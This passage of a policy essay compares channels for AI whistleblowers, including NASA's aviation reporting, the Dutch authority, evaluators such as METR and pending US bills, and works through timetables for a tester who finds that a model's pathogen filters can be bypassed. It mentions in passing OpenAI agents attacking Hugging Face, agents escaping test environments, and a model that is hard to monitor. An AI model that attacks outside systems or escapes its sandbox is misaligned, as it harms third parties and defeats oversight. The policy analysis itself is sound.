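Each form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the sender to clarify something. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroy the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality. The protection does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

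A pilot who has broken a rule can use the receipt to avoid punishment. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
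- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence, except in cases of crime or accident, but it can act on information from other sources.

This immunity protects people from the regulator, not from their employer. It suits a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude, and it might suit an AI engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access during a test. The tester in the test case has made no such mistake and mainly fears the managers. Removing names would also give less protection to a member of a small testing team than to one of the thousands of pilots who use a busy airport.

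### Ignored warnings near Washington's airport

When a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert an organisation able to fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. Pilots' reports have also influenced industry-wide rules, including a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents this work has prevented.

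NASA cannot order anyone to respond to an alert. It can send urgent information to the FAA promptly, but only after removing the names. Once analysts have returned the identification strip to the sender, they can no longer ask that person questions or tell them what happened to the report. Even NASA's rapid analyses for government agencies typically take two to ten working days.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington. The collision killed 67 people, according to the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents. Pilots had warned of such a collision for years. *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision*, an Associated Press review carried by Lincoln Daily News, found scores of relevant reports in NASA's database over two decades. In one, from May 2024, a helicopter passed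 about 300 feet below an airliner.

Investigators later compared NASA's reports with those in several other systems. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that the systems together had received more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. Flight-tracking data showed even more danger, with planes and helicopters coming within 500 feet of each other between five and six times a month from 2018 to early 2025. But few of the people who needed these data knew about them, and the FAA did not adopt a working group's proposals to make the helicopter route safer.

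The collision does not show that pilots should have reported to the FAA instead. The FAA ran some of the other systems and had the power to move the helicopters, but it did not act on the information it already had. Price also found that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and that the army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. NASA's independence helped it collect warnings that others missed, but NASA could not make anyone act on them.

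A system like NASA's could still help AI developers learn from one another's mistakes. If one company found that its agents could escape from a common type of test environment, an independent body could warn the others without naming the engineer responsible. But NASA finds many patterns by comparing thousands of reports, and a few AI developers would produce far fewer. NASA also publishes reports in a searchable database, which would be unsafe for test results about biological weapons.

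### The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority

The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, which opened in July 2016, is a broader model: a public body that helps whistleblowers from any industry. It does not answer to the ministries or companies that people report. One department gives insiders free, confidential advice, and another investigates wrongdoing and retaliation. The law separates the two departments, so someone can discuss a concern with an adviser without starting an investigation.

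Several hundred people a year ask the authority for advice, but it completes only a handful of investigations. By the end of 2017 it had not finished any. Its leaders disagreed about how it should work, its chair resigned that year, and the government brought in a former senior civil servant to review what had gone wrong. It later began publishing investigations under new leadership. Insiders who trusted it with reports in its first 18 months did so before it was ready to investigate them.

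A 2023 law implementing the EU's Whistleblower Directive made the authority one of the official recipients of external reports. It handles matters that do not belong to a more specialised regulator. Dutch law goes further than the Directive requires by also covering serious dangers to public health and safety, so a tester in Amsterdam would have a reasonable claim to protection even if the developer had not broken the AI Act.

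The authority can investigate and recommend changes, but it cannot make a company follow them. It also has no laboratory for testing AI models. Its advisers could help the tester choose a recipient within days, but its investigations take far longer than the ten days before the release.

### Britain's proposed Office of the Whistleblower

Campaigners in Britain want an Office of the Whistleblower with more power than the Dutch authority. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, has introduced bills to create one, and MPs have introduced others. Kramer's 2022 version would have let the office direct investigations, order compensation for people who suffered retaliation, and set standards for how organisations handle reports. None of these bills has become law, and bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's support.

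An independent office covering every industry would help a tester who does not know whether to call the Health and Safety Executive or the borough council. It could also order compensation without the tester having to go to an employment tribunal. But it would mostly receive disclosures about hospitals, banks and schools, and would need outside specialists to judge an AI model. The power to order compensation would not let it delay a model's release.

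### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In AI, private evaluators come closest to an independent recipient with technical skill. They test models or investigate accidents, usually by agreement with the developer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack. Korbak was its technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

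OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 8 October the researchers published a letter disputing this. They denied acting improperly in their contacts with METR, and denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about difficulties in monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

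Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to an opinion article that Koch co-wrote, Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

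Wang was given a different reason, that she had looked at an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it. Koch's article adds that Wang opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but it did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

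A company with dangerous technology needs rules about what employees may send outside, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule or were too frank. Critics find the timing suspicious. Koch and his co-authors note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. This makes the episode embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not show which account is right.

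### Telling an evaluator is not like telling an authority

Researchers who disclose to METR may have little whistleblower protection, even if they are right about everything. California's SB 53 does not name METR as a recipient, so an employee who gave the same document to METR and the attorney general could be protected only for the disclosure to the attorney general.

The company's permission to speak with an evaluator would not reliably protect an employee. Managers could later treat an approved conversation as ordinary work, or "duty speech", which American states do not protect consistently, according to Ganz and Koch. Without approval, they could call the conversation a leak.

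Ganz and Koch want the law to protect duty speech and to cover evaluators and their employees, who may themselves discover a danger. They also want courts to presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. That presumption would not help someone who had spoken only to an evaluator unless the law also recognised evaluators as recipients of protected reports.

In Britain, the law might protect a worker who confidentially warned a respected evaluator, but the worker could not be sure until a tribunal ruled. The same is true of a report to AISI.

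The dismissals could also make evaluators less useful. The three researchers worried in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. Employees who still speak to METR may now ask a lawyer to approve every message. An evaluator that openly invited complaints would give companies another reason to restrict its access, and a government safety institute would face the same problem.

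### Third Opinion: expert advice before a report

An insider may want to know whether a worry is justified before taking it to anyone with power. AIWI, the nonprofit that Koch founded, offers a service called Third Opinion for this purpose. According to Ganz and Koch, an insider can anonymously question independent experts through a secure platform. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together, and the insider should not reveal confidential information.

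The tester might ask, for example, what evidence would show that a filter could stop a determined user from getting help with a pathogen. The expert could describe the tests a careful developer would run, and the tester could compare them with what the managers did. The tester might decide not to report if the managers had run all of them, but would have a much clearer warning to give an authority if they had skipped an obvious one.

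The restriction on confidential information protects the insider, but it also prevents the expert from examining the records the dispute depends on. At a small developer, even a general question might reveal who asked it. Third Opinion is therefore better for preparing a disclosure than for receiving one. AIWI also offers insiders grants for their defence and helps them find lawyers, many of whom work for free. A lawyer can hear the full story in confidence and explain which recipients the law covers.

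### Anthropic's 72-hour clause

Some bills would give evaluators a formal role in warning the government. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026, like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to use outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An insider could then speak to an evaluator knowing that it could not legally share a serious finding with the developer alone.

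Other parts of the draft weaken this duty. Hashim explains that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any required standards. The Commerce Department would need a federal court's permission to block the model, and would have to make its own detailed case instead of relying on the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

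Suppose the tester speaks to an evaluator ten days before the release. If the evaluator needs four days to test the filters and uses all 72 hours to report, the department has three days left to prepare a case and persuade a judge. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's limits on state AI laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

### Who would pay for an independent body?

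An evaluator paid by developers risks losing business if it displeases them. One funded by donations can avoid this, but donors may lose interest or have their own views about AI. NASA's system gets public money, but the money comes from the regulator whose role made pilots reluctant to report. In 2025 some pilots worried about cuts to the program, although AOPA had been told that the program was only under routine review.

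Legislators could reduce these risks by giving an independent AI body its own budget for several years at a time. They could also name it as a recipient of protected disclosures and let it demand documents. It would then be a public authority, and insiders might be less willing to share half-formed doubts with it. NASA avoids this problem partly because it cannot punish anyone. A body that could delay a model's release would need to win trust another way, such as by keeping its advisers separate from its investigators, as the Dutch do.

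Insiders' trust is still valuable. An evaluator's researchers can discuss an ambiguous test result with the person who ran it without first deciding whether it amounts to a breach of the law. Many insiders will know the researchers' work and may find them easier to approach than a government lawyer. But trust and expertise won't help much if the insider loses a job over the conversation or the company ignores the evaluator.

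### The test case at an independent body

The tester in San Francisco could take the records to an evaluator that is already testing the model. Like AISI, the evaluator could probably judge the filters within days, but the managers could ignore its advice.

A confidentiality agreement might also stop the evaluator from publishing its findings. The evaluator could warn the government, but officials would then have only a few days to decide what to do. Meanwhile, the company might check who had contacted the evaluator and dismiss the tester for sharing secrets.

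| Test | NASA-style system for AI | Private evaluator | General authority on the Dutch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Immunity from the regulator, but no protection from the employer | Poor in the US, uncertain in Britain | Good, including for serious dangers that break no law |
| Technical competence | Good if it hired AI specialists | Strong | Weak: needs outside experts |
| Secure receipt | Strong in a large workforce, weaker in a small team | Varies with the evaluator and its contracts | Good: separate, confidential advice |
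| Power to act | Can only send alerts | Can only persuade | Can investigate and recommend, but not give orders |
| Speed | Up to five working days for first screening | Days if it has the model | Days for advice, months or longer for an investigation |
| Independence | Good, but the regulator may control its funding | Partial: needs developers' cooperation | Good |
| Duty to answer | A receipt, but no result | None in law | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback normally in three months |

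The tester would do better to go to an independent body for advice first. A lawyer could spend the first day working out which authority the law allows the tester to approach, while an expert answered general questions about the filters. The tester could take the records to that authority on the second day, with eight days left before the release.

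## Should there be one recipient or several, and how would reports move between them?

A law can protect insiders who report to any of several official bodies, or only those who report to one named office. With several recipients, an insider can go to another if one ignores the warning. A single office is easier to find, and the government can put its few AI specialists there.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

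The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the main American proposal for several recipients. It would protect an insider who goes to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It would also cover reports to managers, so the overruled tester's protection would begin with the first internal warning.

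Employees, former employees and contractors could report three things:

- a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI;
- a "substantial and specific danger" to people's safety or health, or to the country's security, if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back and twice their lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

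In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They argue that an insider would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. In the test case, the managers did respond, by reading the results and deciding that the filters would work. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, which weakens the objection somewhat. But no federal whistleblower law has used the phrase, so a lawyer could not tell the tester how a court would read it.

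The bill puts duties on employers but not on recipients. It creates no office to receive reports, sets no deadline, and does not require anyone to read them.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. But the Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its defence bill to the floor. POGO reported in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the version its committee had written. In that case, the negotiators would decide whether to include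 any amendment that senators had hoped to add on the floor.

### The case for a single office

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law set up a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. It suggests that Congress might go further and make this the only route the law protects. This restriction is partly a concession to companies, which worry that a broad law would let employees pass trade secrets to almost anyone. If the law protected only reports to an office with secure computers and trained staff, Congress could more safely protect a wider range of warnings.

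Railway and road transport laws already direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems. LawAI thought the natural choice for AI might be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, if it kept collecting safety information from developers.

A single office would also gain experience faster. At the nuclear industry's rate of reporting, employees of five frontier developers would make about 15 reports a year. If five recipients shared these equally, each would receive three, too few to justify keeping a biologist and a cybersecurity specialist on call. Insiders would also know where to report. In 2025, seven in ten reports that outsiders sent to the European Medicines Agency concerned matters outside its powers. A company could prevent that mistake by naming the single office in a workplace notice.

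### The case for a choice

The best argument for several recipients is that any single one may fail. The Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence held up the 2019 complaint about President Trump, and Congress learned of it only because the inspector general could tell the committees that it existed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce alone would decide whether to act on any warning about a model. An insider who distrusts the Secretary needs another recipient, and an official who knows the insider has one is less likely to ignore a report.

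The National Whistleblower Center adds that insiders may encounter different risks while developing, testing and releasing a model. For example, the FBI would handle the theft of a model, and the SEC would handle a lie to shareholders.

A second recipient is not always a gain, however. Suppose that a well-staffed single office would act on 60 per cent of sound warnings, and that a second recipient would act on 30 per cent of those the first one missed. The two together would act on

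0.6 + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.72.

Now suppose that dividing the specialists between them lowers the first figure to 45 per cent and the second to 25 per cent:

0.45 + (0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 0.59.

The insider would be slightly worse off than with one good office. The report would also be more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, sending it to four of them raises the chance of a leak to about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). All these figures are invented, but they suggest a compromise in which several bodies may receive a report but only one assesses it. The others would be useful mainly for monitoring the assessor, which they can do without laboratories of their own.

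### What an insider may hand over

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The tester's records could well qualify. Anyone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers federal immunity for confidential reports to American officials and lawyers, but only if they act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The danger the tester suspects may not be a violation. SB 53 would bar the company from firing the tester for reporting the danger to the attorney general, but the company might still sue over the documents.

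The same gap could undermine the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects only a "lawful act". A company could argue that the bill does not protect someone who hands over secret records without immunity, because doing so is unlawful. A court might well reject that argument, since the bill counts a poor response to a serious danger as an "AI violation". Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every confidential report that an AI whistleblower law protects.

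Until then, a lawyer would look for a law that the company may have broken, such as SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own safety framework. The insider needs only to suspect a violation. If the lawyer finds no such law, the tester could describe the records in general terms, and an authority with the legal power to demand them could then do so.

Most recipients cannot lawfully see certain other material. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information, so a developer's employee who works on secret government projects could not send details of them to an ordinary member's office. American export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. An American office might need a licence to share a file with the UK's AI Security Institute, and would have to check which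 of its own staff could open the file.

The most dangerous details may be legal to disclose, and LawAI warns that a law protecting public disclosure could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Even a confidential report should come in two parts. The tester's first message could state the type of weapon, the release date and that a user can get around the model's refusals. The tester should send the prompts that do this, and the model's answers, only when a specialist can receive them on a secure computer. Nobody needs the model's weights to judge the first message, and an insider who copied them would create a new danger.

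### How several recipients could work together

If several bodies may receive reports, they need a way to share them. In their July 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch say insiders should be able to report anonymously to attorneys general, agencies, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. They list what each agency should provide but say little about how reports would pass from one to another.

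The recipients could start by sharing one secure inbox that, like the AI Office's, lets officials question an insider who stays anonymous. A senator's office or a state hotline could then give callers a link to the inbox instead of taking test records by email.

Staff would next have to decide which reports are urgent. *Trust but Verify*, a study led by Scott Singer, lists how to sort information about AI incidents among the choices California still faces in carrying out SB 53. The time left before harm becomes irreversible is a better guide than how shocking the allegation sounds. A report about a model that the public will be able to download next week should come before one about a more dangerous model that will stay inside the company for months. Some reports treated as urgent will prove mistaken, and each of these will take up a few days of specialists' time.

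A recipient that cannot assess a report should send it to the one that can, under a case number and without the insider's name. The documents may still contain a user name or a hidden mark that shows whose copy they came from, so the receiving office should not show the company the originals.

The sending office should also remain responsible until the receiving office confirms in writing that it has the case. Under this rule, the Department of Labor would have learned within days that nobody at the FDA had read the first complaint about Abbott's infant formula.

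According to Ganz and Koch, an agency doesn't need to employ its own experts if it has "ready access to" them. Several recipients could therefore share one outside assessor, such as a safety institute. They would need to agree in advance on secrecy, payment and access to models, because ten days is too short to negotiate a contract.

### Deadlines and what happens when nobody answers

Ganz and Koch recommend the EU Directive's deadlines as a model, but seven days for an acknowledgement and three months for an answer are far too long for the tester, who has ten days. If the first office loses the report, the tester won't find out until day seven, which leaves a second office only three days. If acknowledgements were due within 24 hours, the second office would have nine days.

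Transfers need deadlines as well. The Directive requires an authority without jurisdiction to forward a report "within a reasonable time", which could mean weeks. When the danger is urgent, a day should be enough, because the sender does not have to investigate the report before forwarding it.

If a recipient doesn't respond, the insider should be free to go to another official body without losing protection. Automatic escalation would be better still, because an insider under stress would not have to decide when to give up on the first office. If nobody confirmed an urgent report within 24 hours, the shared inbox could alert an inspector general and a second recipient that the case was overdue, without necessarily showing them the hazardous details.

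It is harder to decide whether the law should also protect insiders who go public as a last resort. Ganz and Koch do not recommend this protection in their guide, because American law has no precedent for it. But that same month they joined Gitau and Sayidali in recommending it for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Gitau and colleagues would protect insiders who go public after official channels have failed to act "within a reasonable period", when those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but would exclude classified information. They argue that insiders must otherwise choose between using a channel that does not work and losing all protection.

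Their argument is strong for a danger that the insider can describe safely, such as poor security. In the test case, however, even a public warning without technical details might send people looking for the weakness once the model was on sale. If Congress accepts the proposal, it should exclude instructions that would help an attacker, classified or not, and define a reasonable period in hours.

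Finally, the recipients should publish what they did with the reports. Ganz and Koch ask for the number of cases, their outcomes and the time each took. A shared case number would stop three agencies from each counting the same report as a separate case. To protect the people who reported, the figures should cover the whole industry, not individual companies.

### Ten days under each design

Suppose Congress has created a federal AI office with specialists on call, and a senior official can suspend a model for 45 days, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the July FRONTIER Act. Under the single-channel design, the law protects only reports made to that office. Under the multiple-recipient design, the tester may choose among several recipients, which must forward urgent reports to the office within a day. The company plans to release the model on day 10. The tester reports on day 0 under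 the first design, but spends that day choosing a recipient with a lawyer under the second.

| Day | Single channel | Several recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tester sends a short warning to the federal office | Tester and lawyer choose California's attorney general |
| 1 | Office acknowledges it, marks it urgent and collects the test records | Attorney general's staff acknowledge it and forward it without the tester's name |
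| 2 | Office orders the company to supply the model and its recent safety decisions | Federal office accepts the case and collects the records through the shared inbox |
| 3 | Company supplies them | Federal office sends its order to the company |
| 4 | Specialists start trying to get past the filters | Company supplies the model and decisions |
| 5–6 | Tests continue | Specialists try to get past the filters |
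| 7 | Company answers the findings | Tests finish |
| 8 | Official decides whether to suspend the model | Company answers the findings |
| 9 | One day in reserve | Official decides whether to suspend the model |

Both timetables are optimistic. Three days of testing could show whether the filters hold, but not whether the model's advice works in a laboratory. The official would have to decide without knowing whether it does.

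The single channel could fail on day 1 if the tester had already told someone else. For example, this law would not protect an employee for calling the attorney general's hotline, even if they didn't know about the federal office. The channel could also fail that day if nobody was watching the inbox during a holiday or a government shutdown. The tester would notice that no acknowledgement had come, but the law would offer nowhere else to report. On day 8, the official could refuse to act. The tester might then have proof from the government's own specialists that the filters fail, but no protected way to show it to Congress.

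With several recipients, a report is most likely to go wrong on day 1, when the person at the hotline may not recognise the danger or may send the report to a consumer agency. If the tester writes to three bodies at once, each may assume that another is handling it. Coordination also failed within the SEC, where two offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other. On day 3, two authorities might send the company separate questions about biology, and managers could work out who had complained by comparing them.

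The design helps on day 9 only if the other recipients know what is happening. The attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order if the federal official refused to act, and a Senate committee could call the official that afternoon. Neither could do much if it first heard of the refusal after the release. As soon as the tests finish, the federal office should therefore send its specialists' findings to the body that received the report, giving that body's lawyers two days to prepare.

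A company could defeat either timetable by taking a week to supply the model. The office needs the power to delay the release by one day for every day the company is late. Otherwise a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to let its lawyers argue about the order.

### Which laws would have to change?

No American law now gives any official the combination of duties and powers that these timetables assume. The FRONTIER Act would supply a power to suspend models, but its July version neither protects insiders nor gives them a channel for a danger that has not yet caused harm. Other laws would need narrower changes:

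| Law or bill | As it stands | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law | Cover dangers that a whistleblower law lets insiders report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Several recipients, with no duties | Drop "failure to appropriately respond", name the office that assesses reports, and set deadlines |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general and the emergency services office may share reports; contractors have no protection | Require both to forward urgent reports within a day, and protect contractors and people who report to either |
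| EU Whistleblower Directive | Seven days to acknowledge a report, three months for feedback | Add a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers |
| Employment Rights Act (UK) | Protects disclosures to prescribed persons, but does not make them pass a report on | Require them to refer urgent reports to a body that can assess them |

The American bill covers a developer's own contractors, but probably not the staff of an outside evaluator that tests a model under a partnership. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and to name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients, because the states have legislated faster than Congress.

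California, New York and Illinois already protect some reports to their own authorities, so Congress could create a single channel only by overriding those laws and taking protection away from people who have it now. If Congress named one federal office and left the state laws alone, the tester in San Francisco could still go to California's attorney general, and the country would have several recipients with nothing connecting them.
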